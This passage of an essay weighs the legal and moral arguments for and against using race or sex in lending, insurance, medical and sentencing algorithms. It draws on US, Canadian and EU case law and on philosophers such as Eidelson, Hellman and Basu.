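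The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes. Lenders may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance. But NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that they need evidence that, without the programme, each borrower would have been denied credit because of that characteristic. NCLC, a consumer group, expects this burden to end most of the remaining programmes. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that programmes run by non-profits or backed by government are largely unaffected.

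The bureau reasons that a programme for women discriminates against men, and that only women being unable to get credit because of their sex could justify it. It sees no such need because the Act already forbids lenders to refuse credit because of sex. This reasoning does not account for cases like the invented lender, which obeys the ban on considering sex while 190 women who would have repaid still go without loans.

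Critics of the proposal also objected that the bureau's standard would make the exemption useless. Congress put the exemption for these programmes in the same 1976 law that banned racial discrimination in lending, so it evidently expected some people to need the programmes despite the ban. The bureau replies that credit markets and anti-discrimination law have changed greatly since then, and that the Act lets it set the standards for these programmes.

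The bureau cites *Students for Fair Admissions* and *Ames* in support, but neither settles the question. *Students for Fair Admissions* concerned universities. The bureau says *Ames* affirmed that civil rights laws contain no exception allowing discrimination against majority groups, but the Court's ruling was narrower and concerned evidence. The bureau declined to decide whether the Act's exemption is unconstitutional.

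Other agencies have also withdrawn their support. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Federal Agencies Rescind SPCP Authorization* reports that in March the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, told the two companies to stop supporting these programmes. On 25 August the bureau and six other agencies rescinded a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to create such programmes, according to the credit union regulator (NCUA, 2026). Place's *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (2026) reports that some banks had already closed theirs. Community bankers objected that without race or sex as a criterion, the programmes would do less for underserved areas (Independent Banker, *Agencies rescind SPCP statement*, 2026).

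A lender can still offer better terms to people with low incomes or in particular neighbourhoods, provided the offer is open to everyone who meets the criteria and the criteria are not a pretext for race or sex. This would reach some of the women the blind model underrates. It would miss those with good incomes and short careers, and include men whose risk the model had judged correctly or understated.

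### Is a more accurate prediction a preference?

The lender could use sex in two ways. It could estimate women's risk at 5% and men's at 10%, then apply the same 8% limit to both. Or it could accept women with a true risk of up to 10% while holding men to 8%. The second is clearly a preference, but scholars disagree about whether the first is too.

Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that people are too quick to treat every use of race in an algorithm as affirmative action. In her view, many steps to remove bias from a model don't treat anyone unequally, so they need no special justification. Deborah Hellman also argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the law permits more uses of race than most people assume, particularly when race only helps determine which other facts are predictive. The bowel cancer model that gave family history a different weight for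 Black and white patients used race partly in this way.

The main obstacle to this view is *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees contribute nearly 15% more to their pensions than men because women live longer on average. The department's statistics were right, but the Supreme Court held that it had broken Title VII, because the law protects individuals and many women die younger than the average man. A man refused a loan could make the same argument, since 720 of the 800 men in the example would have repaid. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* accepted accuracy as a reason to use sex in a risk score, but it was not applying Title VII or lending law.

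Accuracy is also a risky defence for anyone trying to help disadvantaged groups. In the audit of a real lender described earlier, adding race and sex to the model raised women's approval rate but lowered Black borrowers'. If a court allowed any use of an attribute that improved predictions, it would allow both changes. It could distinguish them by allowing the attribute only as a remedy, but it would then have to treat the correction for women as a form of affirmative action.

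In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang justify the use of race as a remedy. They think the cases on university admissions threaten most methods of making algorithms fairer, so they rely on cases about government contracts. Those cases let a public body use race to correct discrimination for which it bears some responsibility, if it measures the damage and limits the remedy accordingly. After *Callais*, this justification is still available but very narrow. A city that had illegally refused contracts to Black-owned firms might qualify, but a public lender whose model had merely averaged two groups together probably wouldn't, because no past violation caused the error.

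In her later article, Xiang proposes that courts examine causes. US statutes generally define discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected attribute. Suppose a lender's model that ignores sex refuses a woman with three years of work experience. If she had been a man, employers would have hired her sooner, and she would have had five years of experience and been approved. On this view, her sex caused the refusal by shortening her career, and a model that uses sex to cancel that effect reduces discrimination. A court could equally keep her experience at three years, change only her sex, and find that the model would still refuse her, so her sex did not cause the refusal. The result depends on whether the court treats her career as part of her application or as an effect of her sex.

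Xiang connects this choice to two principles in discrimination law. Anti-classification forbids sorting people by a protected attribute, whatever the purpose. Under anti-subordination, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires considering the attribute. The recent rulings favour the first principle for race. *Callais* describes "allowing race to play any part in government decisionmaking" as a departure from the usual constitutional rule, and gives little weight to the continuing effects of discrimination in society, which a causal correction would try to remove. That makes all four scholars' proposals harder to defend legally when a public body wants to use race. They are easier to defend for sex, which neither *Callais* nor *Students for Fair Admissions* concerned. For private companies, the statutes matter more than the Constitution.

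### Using the attribute before the decision

Using the attribute to design or test a model carries less legal risk than using it to judge an applicant. In *Ricci*, the Court objected that New Haven discarded results after candidates had studied for the exam and taken it. But it said Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

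Suppose the lender builds 50 models that don't use sex and are about equally profitable. One of them uses the length of a person's longest job instead of total experience. A separate team tests all 50 on past borrowers whose sex is known and finds that this one predicts women's repayments much better, so the lender adopts it. A man and a woman with identical applications now get identical scores, so the man can't point to the woman's approval as proof of discrimination.

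He might still object that the lender chose the model because of sex. The revised commentary to Regulation B forbids designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies to advantage or disadvantage people by a protected characteristic. The lender could best answer that it wanted an accurate model and had found a costly error. Its position would be weaker if the only reason it had recorded was that it wanted to approve more women. The pending Supreme Court case on school admissions in Maryland could affect how courts judge a neutral rule with that kind of purpose.

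*Callais* similarly distinguishes between using race to draw an electoral map and using it to check the result. People who challenge a map must offer alternatives drawn without race as a criterion. But if a state's own districting program produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state rejects all of them without a legitimate reason, a court may infer discrimination. Someone has to count voters by race to notice that pattern. In lending, the same approach would let an expert compare results by sex but not use sex to build an alternative model.

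Auditing without changing anything is the legally safest use of the attribute. Husch Blackwell reads the new lending rule as allowing lenders to keep monitoring outcomes by group. But Xiang found that fear of liability had discouraged companies from both measuring and correcting bias. A search for a better neutral model may also fail, as it did with the diabetes calculator.

### Remedies in Canada and the European Union

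Section 15(1) of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of Canada's constitution, guarantees equality without discrimination. Under section 15(2), that guarantee does not rule out programmes intended to improve the conditions of disadvantaged people, including those disadvantaged because of race, sex or disability.

The leading case is *R. v. Kapp* (2008). The federal government had given three Aboriginal bands the exclusive right to fish for salmon at the mouth of the Fraser River for 24 hours. Commercial fishers, most of them non-Aboriginal, fished in protest and argued that the government had discriminated against them by race. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim and held that a programme is not discriminatory under Section 15 if the government shows that it has a genuine remedial purpose and targets a disadvantaged group. In *Alberta v. Cunningham* (2011) the court added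 that the distinctions a programme draws must serve or advance its purpose.

The Charter binds governments, but the Canadian Human Rights Act, which covers banks, has a similar exception for special programmes. A Canadian version of the invented lender could design a programme to reduce women's disadvantage in credit. It would have more difficulty adding sex to its model purely to raise profits, even if the same women got the same loans, because the exception depends on the programme's aim. This focus on aims is also a weakness, because a well-meant programme may survive without evidence that it works. The test in *Kapp* is only whether a government could reasonably expect its programme to help.

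EU law permits positive action, within tighter limits. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states keep or adopt specific advantages at work for the under-represented sex. In *Kalanke* (1995) the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar German rule because an employer could still choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a candidate over a better-qualified one of the opposite sex.

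An EU directive on goods and services, including credit, lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to sex. It doesn't give individual lenders a general right to decide that their own models need correcting. A European lender would therefore have a stronger legal basis for its programme if a national law authorised it.

### Insurance prices after Test-Achats

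The EU has been stricter about using sex only to improve accuracy. The same directive required insurers to stop charging men and women different prices, but let countries keep the difference where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer organization, challenged the exemption, and in 2011 the Court of Justice struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012. The court held that an exemption with no time limit conflicted with the directive's goal of equal treatment.

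Suppose half of an insurer's young drivers are women, and the insurer pays €400 a year in claims for each woman and €800 for each man. If it sets separate prices to cover these claims, women pay €400 and men pay €800. With a single price, everyone pays €600, so each woman pays €200 more and each man €200 less. In other kinds of insurance, such as pensions, a single rate helps women. Because women live longer on average, insurers used to pay them a smaller yearly pension for the same savings.

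*How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality*, a 2017 article in the Guardian, reported that the gap between British men's and women's average car insurance premiums had grown since the ban on pricing by gender. That doesn't prove that insurers evaded the ban, because men tend to drive further and own more expensive cars, and insurers are still allowed to charge for both. But the economist Stephen McDonald found signs that British insurers had begun to charge young drivers in mostly male occupations more relative to those in mostly female ones.

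A young woman who works as a plasterer could therefore lose the lower price that insurers used to give women and also pay extra because most people in her trade are men.

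## Moral arguments for blindness when blindness has a cost

The EU's ban on pricing insurance by sex makes young women pay more for car insurance than their claims would justify. One possible defense of the ban is that charging people by sex is wrong, whatever happens to premiums. Another is that ignoring sex usually has better results, since institutions have so often used it against women.

Evidence of harm counts against only the second defence. If a rule exists because it usually helps disadvantaged groups, proof that it hurts one of them is a reason to change it. But if using the attribute is wrong in itself, the same proof shows only that doing the right thing causes harm. A person who holds this view could accept every figure on missed diabetes cases and still want doctors to use the blind calculator. The amount of harm can still matter to that person, because many people think an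 act that is wrong in itself can be justified when the alternative is bad enough.

### Whether people still want blindness once they know the cost

People who object to algorithms that use race rarely explain which defence of blindness they have in mind. In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers tried to find out with an experiment. In July 2020 they asked a representative sample of 1,009 American adults about risk scores that help judges decide whom to jail before trial. Half were asked about race and half about sex.

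Some respondents chose between a blind score and an aware one without reading about the consequences. Of those asked about race, 90% preferred the blind score, including 76% who strongly preferred it. Of those asked about sex, 65% preferred the blind score.

Others first read a short argument for the aware score. For race, they read that police often arrest Black men for minor offences and let white men go, so three past arrests are weaker evidence that a Black man is dangerous, and a score that ignores race overstates his risk. For sex, they read that women commit less violent crime, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer blind) to 3 (strongly prefer aware), the average answer about race rose from roughly −2 to about 0. The average answer about sex started higher and also ended near 0. Only about 60 people read each version, but the change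 for race was far too large to be chance. Surveys of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers found effects of similar size.

Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people value blindness as a way to get fair outcomes and don't regard it as a moral absolute. They have better evidence that people don't regard blindness as absolute than that people value it for fair outcomes. Another group of respondents saw only the outcomes. The race-blind score released 50 of every 100 defendants of each race, and the race-aware score released between 30 and 70 of every 100 Black defendants. Support for the race-aware score rose with the number it released, but never as high as among people who had read the argument about arrests. Many of those readers said they favoured the race-aware score because it would be more accurate, and almost none mentioned that it would release more Black defendants.

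An earlier survey of 100 online workers, cited by the researchers, fits this pattern. Only 21% thought it fair to use race in such a score, but 42% did if it made the predictions more accurate. Perhaps people were objecting to scoring a Black man's record inaccurately. That objection is about how the system treats him, and it would hold even if release rates never changed.

The argument the respondents read was also one-sided, and the part about race may not apply to real scores. The federal tool for supervising offenders, for example, leaves out race, but its scores meant about the same for Black and white people. And a poll showing that few people hold a principle doesn't show that the principle is mistaken.

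### Judging each person as an individual

Three cases help test the moral arguments. In the first, a doctor offers an Asian American patient a diabetes test because her ethnicity raises her estimated risk. In the second, a judge gives a man a longer sentence because a risk score counts his sex. In the third, a user mentions that she is Muslim, and a chat assistant tells her that she can ask an employer for an exception to its ban on headwear.

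The most familiar argument that all three are wrong is that people should be judged as individuals. The US Supreme Court has relied on this idea for decades, but the legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson writes in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* that it has hardly tried to explain what the idea means. If it just means deciding case by case with plenty of detail, then a blind score is less individual than one that uses the sensitive attribute, because it groups a patient with more people who differ from her.

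Eidelson thinks the phrase should mean respect for a person's ability to shape their own life. To judge someone fairly, you have to consider the choices that made them who they are. A storekeeper who sees a Black customer and ignores everything about him except his race fails to do this. So does an employer who rejects a man for an old conviction despite clear evidence that he has changed. Respect of this kind can require considering more information, but it "never requires excluding true and relevant facts from consideration".

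Treating people as individuals sometimes requires considering their race. Suppose a graduate school treats a close relationship with a professor as a sign of intellectual drive. Professors are more likely to answer white men who ask for mentoring, so a Black woman with one mentor may have shown more drive than a white man with two. An admissions officer who can't consider race will misjudge her character, which the duty to treat her as an individual was supposed to prevent.

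I find this reply convincing when the decision-maker also considers everything else that matters, as the doctor in the diabetes case does by looking at the patient's age, weight and ethnicity. The assistant that considers a user's religion does even better, because religion is much more a matter of choice than race, and giving a Muslim woman the same answer as a fan of baseball caps ignores one of her most important commitments. The assistant that gave a Black user worse advice about savings did the opposite, because it let the user's race override their individual circumstances.

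The longer sentence is harder to justify. Eidelson adds that predictions about what a person will choose must leave room for the person to choose differently. Diabetes isn't a choice, so a doctor who estimates a patient's risk doesn't deny her one. A judge who adds a year because men often reoffend treats the man as if he had already chosen to reoffend. A sentence is also a punishment, and nobody deserves punishment for being male. But this objection applies equally to a score that counts youth or unemployment, so it is an objection to punishing people based on predictions. It gives no special reason to ignore sex when deciding who should get help.

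### Distinctions that demean

Hellman, in *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, argues that it is wrong to distinguish between people when doing so demeans any of them. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it expresses in its social setting, even if the motive is innocent. Times Higher Education's review of her book, also titled *When is Discrimination Wrong?*, gives the example of a university that rejects applicants whose first names begin with D because research had linked those names to lower grades. This would be foolish, but it wouldn't demean anyone called David, because people with that name have no history of being treated as inferior.

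Hellman (2014), in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect*, adds that the person who acts must have power over the person affected. A Black passenger who proudly defied segregation may not have felt humiliated, but the law that sent her to the back of the bus still wronged her, because the state that made it could enforce it.

On this view, the diabetes test is acceptable because it expresses concern for the patient's health, unless the doctor offers it in an insulting way. A judge who lengthened a Black defendant's sentence because of his race would demean him, given that American courts have long treated Black men as dangerous. It's doubtful that lengthening a man's sentence because of his sex demeans him, so anyone who thinks the longer sentence is wrong needs another reason, such as the argument about punishment. Telling a Muslim user about her legal rights demeans nobody. Advice that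 assumes a Black user lacks discipline probably does express something demeaning, though an assistant she can close at any time has less power over her than a judge or an employer.

Critics object that an act can express contempt without violating anyone's rights, and that people disagree about what an act expresses. Hellman responds to the second objection that some interpretations of an act are better than others, so the people affected can be wrong, either seeing contempt that isn't there or missing contempt that is. This response is plausible for segregation but less helpful for a race term in a medical formula, which one patient may see as care and another as an insult.

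Hellman's approach also allows that blindness itself can demean people. In *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, Hellman (2020) considers how failing to supply a basic good such as safe water can carry a social meaning. If a health agency learned that its race-blind calculator was missing thousands of Asian Americans with diabetes and kept it because nobody thought this important, its inaction could express that these patients count for less. Keeping the calculator because Asian patients had asked the agency to would not express this.

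Eidelson's view of social convention is close to Hellman's. Racial distinctions have so often expressed contempt that people may now read contempt into all of them, including harmless ones. He accepts that this can be a reason to avoid a distinction, because the hurt is real. But he thinks a court that enforces blindness for this reason should do so with regret and avoid comparing remedies to segregation, since that comparison helps preserve the insulting meaning.

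### Beliefs that wrong people

Some philosophers think that a belief about a person can wrong them even if the evidence supports it and nobody acts on it. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a waiter, Spencer, who has read research finding that Black diners tip less than white diners on average. When a Black diner sits in his section, Spencer believes the diner will tip badly. Basu asks us to grant that Spencer bears no ill will and has read the research correctly, but she still thinks he wrongs the diner. She compares this to the case of a security guard who believes a customer stole the handbag she is carrying but dislikes his employer too much to stop her. The customer never finds out, but most of us would mind if someone believed this about us.

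Basu openly assumes that Spencer's belief seems wrong and sets out to explain how it could be, so her paper won't persuade someone who thinks only actions can wrong people. In *Radical Moral Encroachment*, she proposes that a belief needs stronger evidence when more is at stake morally. The philosopher Georgi Gardiner disagrees. *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), a Journal Entries podcast about her work, summarizes her position as the view that racist beliefs fail by the ordinary standards of evidence, often because the believer has reasoned badly about statistics. For instance, a group's average may be very weak evidence about an individual member.

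Bolinger gives a more exact account in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*. In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin held a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he had been the first Black member. Almost every other Black man in the building worked there. A woman handed Franklin her coat check and told him to fetch her coat.

Bolinger explains the woman's mistake by saying that she stopped considering the possibility that Franklin was a guest. Statistical evidence alone justifies ruling out a possibility only if being certain would not change what you ought to do. Suppose there was a 95% chance that Franklin worked at the club, that asking him would save her 1 unit of trouble if he did, and that a mistake would do him 10 units of harm. Asking then has an expected value of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45, so she should ask, just as she would if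 she were certain. But people repeatedly mistake Black professionals for staff, and together these mistakes deprive them of standing and opportunities. If her contribution to that pattern raises the harm of a mistake to 30 units, the expected value falls to −0.55, and she should look for someone in uniform instead.

This argument has little force against the diabetes test. A doctor who estimates a patient's risk at 2% is only treating the disease as a possibility, and the test will soon show whether the patient has it. Bolinger allows even stereotyped guesses when the person guessing will discover any error before it can hurt anyone. But a man serving an extra year in prison can't use that year to prove he wouldn't have reoffended. Police officers and parole boards are also likely to make the same assumption about him because he is a man.

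Her account also fits cases where users disclose the attribute themselves. When someone deliberately sends a signal that everyone understands, such as wearing a staff uniform, they have much less reason to complain if others rely on it. A user who mentions that she is Muslim has given the assistant permission to believe it. But she hasn't said that she avoids alcohol or wants a different kind of career advice, and if the assistant assumes these things, it is again guessing from her group membership.

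### Belief in biological races

A race term can also do damage after the decision is made, by encouraging doctors and judges to think of races as natural kinds. Hanna et al. (2019) complain that research on fair algorithms treats race as a fixed attribute rather than a product of society. Basu describes work by the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie on why thinking of races as natural kinds is dangerous. People who think the members of a group share some inner essence are quick to generalise from striking cases, especially bad ones. Most of us would agree that sharks attack bathers, even though few sharks do. In the same way, a doctor could go from a 2% risk of diabetes to a belief that Asian bodies are defective.

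The lung equations show that race terms can entrench beliefs about race, since they turned an assumption about Black bodies into a medical standard. But the argument is about consequences, so it needs evidence of how often race terms change what people believe. That may depend on what people see. A doctor learns something from a form with a box marked "multiply by 1.159 if Black" that she wouldn't learn from a plain recommendation to test. But if the term is hidden, patients can't object to the use of their ethnicity. Explaining that the figure reflects averages in survey data, and may have social causes, would be more honest than hiding the term or showing it without explanation.

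The worry is greater in court, where a score that added points for race would lend official support to the idea that some races are criminal by nature. It hardly applies to the question about headwear, because the assistant's answer is about the law on religious practice.

### Exceptions that others could misuse

A simple ban is easier to defend than a ban with exceptions. Nyarko and colleagues, who are sympathetic to aware algorithms, concede that ending the taboo could lead to deliberate discrimination. They also note that the Supreme Court once accepted curfews and forced relocation for Japanese Americans as necessary against sabotage. The Court allowed these measures under a test for racial distinctions that was meant to be very demanding.

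These moral arguments suggest keeping blindness as the default and requiring strong evidence for any exception. An organization could build a score with and without the sensitive attribute, and use the version that includes it only if that version left the protected group better off. In the audit of the online lender, this rule would have allowed the score to include sex, since doing so raised women's approval rate, but not race, since including it lowered the approval rate for Black borrowers.

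How well this works depends on whether the person affected can check how the attribute is used. A patient can ask why a test was ordered and refuse it. The defendant in *Loomis* couldn't learn whether the secret formula counted his sex for or against him, so the case for a flat ban is much stronger there. With an assistant, the main danger is that the company keeps what the user disclosed and later uses it to set prices or choose advertisements. A rule that lets the assistant use a user's religion only to answer her question would address that danger more directly than a rule against mentioning religion.

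### Ignoring a difference can stigmatise too

The legal scholar Martha Minow disputed the assumption, made in the arguments so far, that blindness is the safe choice. In *Making All the Difference* (1990), she described a "dilemma of difference", in which people can be stigmatised whether their difference is recognised or ignored. For example, schools can put children who don't speak English in a separate class, which can mark them as different, or leave them in an ordinary class they can't follow, which can mark them as failures.

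Minow thought the dilemma came from treating one group's situation as normal. A deaf child stands out in a hearing classroom because everyone else speaks. If the whole class learned to sign, she would stand out much less. The assistant can do something similar by explaining to every user that a shop may ban hats but must try to accommodate religious dress. Changing what counts as normal is a good solution when it has few drawbacks, but a health service that tested everyone above a lower risk threshold, so that no patient was singled out, would give many white patients a test they didn't need.

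In *The American Civil Rights Tradition* (2002), Jack Balkin and Reva Siegel compare a rule against classifying people with the alternative, a rule against subordinating them. They argue that American law has never followed the first rule alone. Concern about subordination has influenced which uses of race the courts regard as classifications. For example, police descriptions of suspects routinely mention race, but courts have generally not treated them as racial classifications.

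The principles often agree, as they did about segregated schools. They conflict when a university gives applicants from under-represented minorities an extra 20 points out of 100. This policy plainly classifies applicants, but it doesn't subordinate anyone if it reduces inequality. A neutral rule can also subordinate people. Moreau, in *Discrimination and Subordination*, points to arrangements that accommodate a privileged group's needs at the expense of others. A single body mass index cut-off that suits white patients and misses diabetes in Asian patients could be an example.

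The principle of opposing subordination sometimes supports blindness. At the online lender, leaving out race made credit cheaper for Black borrowers, so the principle would favour hiding race and revealing sex. It would also allow the diabetes test and the advice about headwear, and forbid giving someone a longer sentence for being Black. It offers less support for objecting to a man's longer sentence based on his sex, since men as a group are not subordinated. It also doesn't explain how to choose between two disadvantaged groups when both need tests and there are too few. Both cases also require a principle about what each person is owed.

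### Help, burden and consent

Many people would accept using an attribute to help someone but not to punish them. The distinction is sound for the diabetes test when there are enough tests for everyone, because the Asian patient's gain takes nothing from anyone else. It is less clear when the same score helps one person and burdens another. For example, adding sex to a reoffending score lowers women's scores and raises men's, but leaving sex out means the state supervises some women more strictly than their risk justifies.

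A court could avoid part of this problem by using sex only to reduce a penalty. Women would benefit from their lower risk, and men would keep their current sex-blind score, so no man would be worse off than he is now. Men would still be treated worse than women with the same record. People who think any distinction by sex is wrong in itself will therefore reject this approach, though those who care only about harm have little reason to.

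Real consent makes a large difference. The patient can decline to give her ethnicity, and the Muslim user raised her religion herself. Rules that require silence can override what people want. Eidelson describes an exercise by the scholars Devon Carbado and Cheryl Harris, who wrote a university application essay based on Barack Obama's memoir and then removed every reference to race. The story no longer made sense, so a rule against mentioning race would not help an applicant who wants to explain his life.

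But one person's consent can affect others. Suppose the invented lender from earlier sections, with 200 female applicants at a 5% risk of default and 800 men at 10%, now refuses anyone above 9.5%. If nobody reveals their sex, the lender scores everyone at 9% and approves them all. If it offers a lower interest rate to women who volunteer their sex, and they all do, it can infer that everyone who stayed silent is a man. The men's score rises to 10% and all 800 lose their loans, although none of them agreed to reveal their sex. Regulation B's ban on considering a refusal to answer is meant to prevent this kind of inference.

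A defendant is in the weakest position because he can't walk away from the court, and the judge may think worse of him if he refuses to answer a question.

### Members who lose, and who speaks for the group

A rule that helps a group on average can still hurt some of its members. If doctors test 100 Asian patients with a 2% risk, about 98 will have had a blood test that finds nothing. None of them has much of a complaint, though, because at that risk each could expect beforehand to gain from the test and so had a reason to agree to it.

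The same reasoning fails for sentencing. Of 100 men in the federal tool's "moderate" group, about 48 would not be arrested again. If a court gave all 100 extra time in prison, those 48 would lose that time for the public's benefit. They could not have expected beforehand to gain from it themselves.

In cases between these, members of a group want different things. Including race in the bowel cancer score would catch about one more recurrence among the Black patients studied and send 47 others for monitoring they didn't need. Patients could reasonably disagree about whether that is better, depending on whether they dread cancer or hospitals more. Where the choice can be left to each patient, a doctor can give both scores and explain the difference, so nobody has to decide for the whole group.

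A lender or a court has to pick one rule for everyone, so it matters whose views it consults. Nyarko and colleagues surveyed the general public, most of whom were choosing a rule for other people. Activists and professional bodies know more about the subject but may not share the priorities of the people they represent.

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no training in AI what would make a credit score fair. Most had taken out a loan, and each session lasted about 95 minutes. The participants explained their ideas in their own words, then used a program to turn those ideas into tests that it could run on a real model. One participant wanted to know how often the model correctly identified good borrowers among foreign workers who had paid late in the past, a group that an expert checking only for sex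 and age would have missed.

The participants proposed tests of both results and procedures, so they didn't all favour blindness or all reject it. Eighteen volunteers can't represent a population, and the study wasn't designed to settle disagreements between them. But the study suggests that a bank could ask the people it scores which attributes they want it to use, and for what, before deciding for them.
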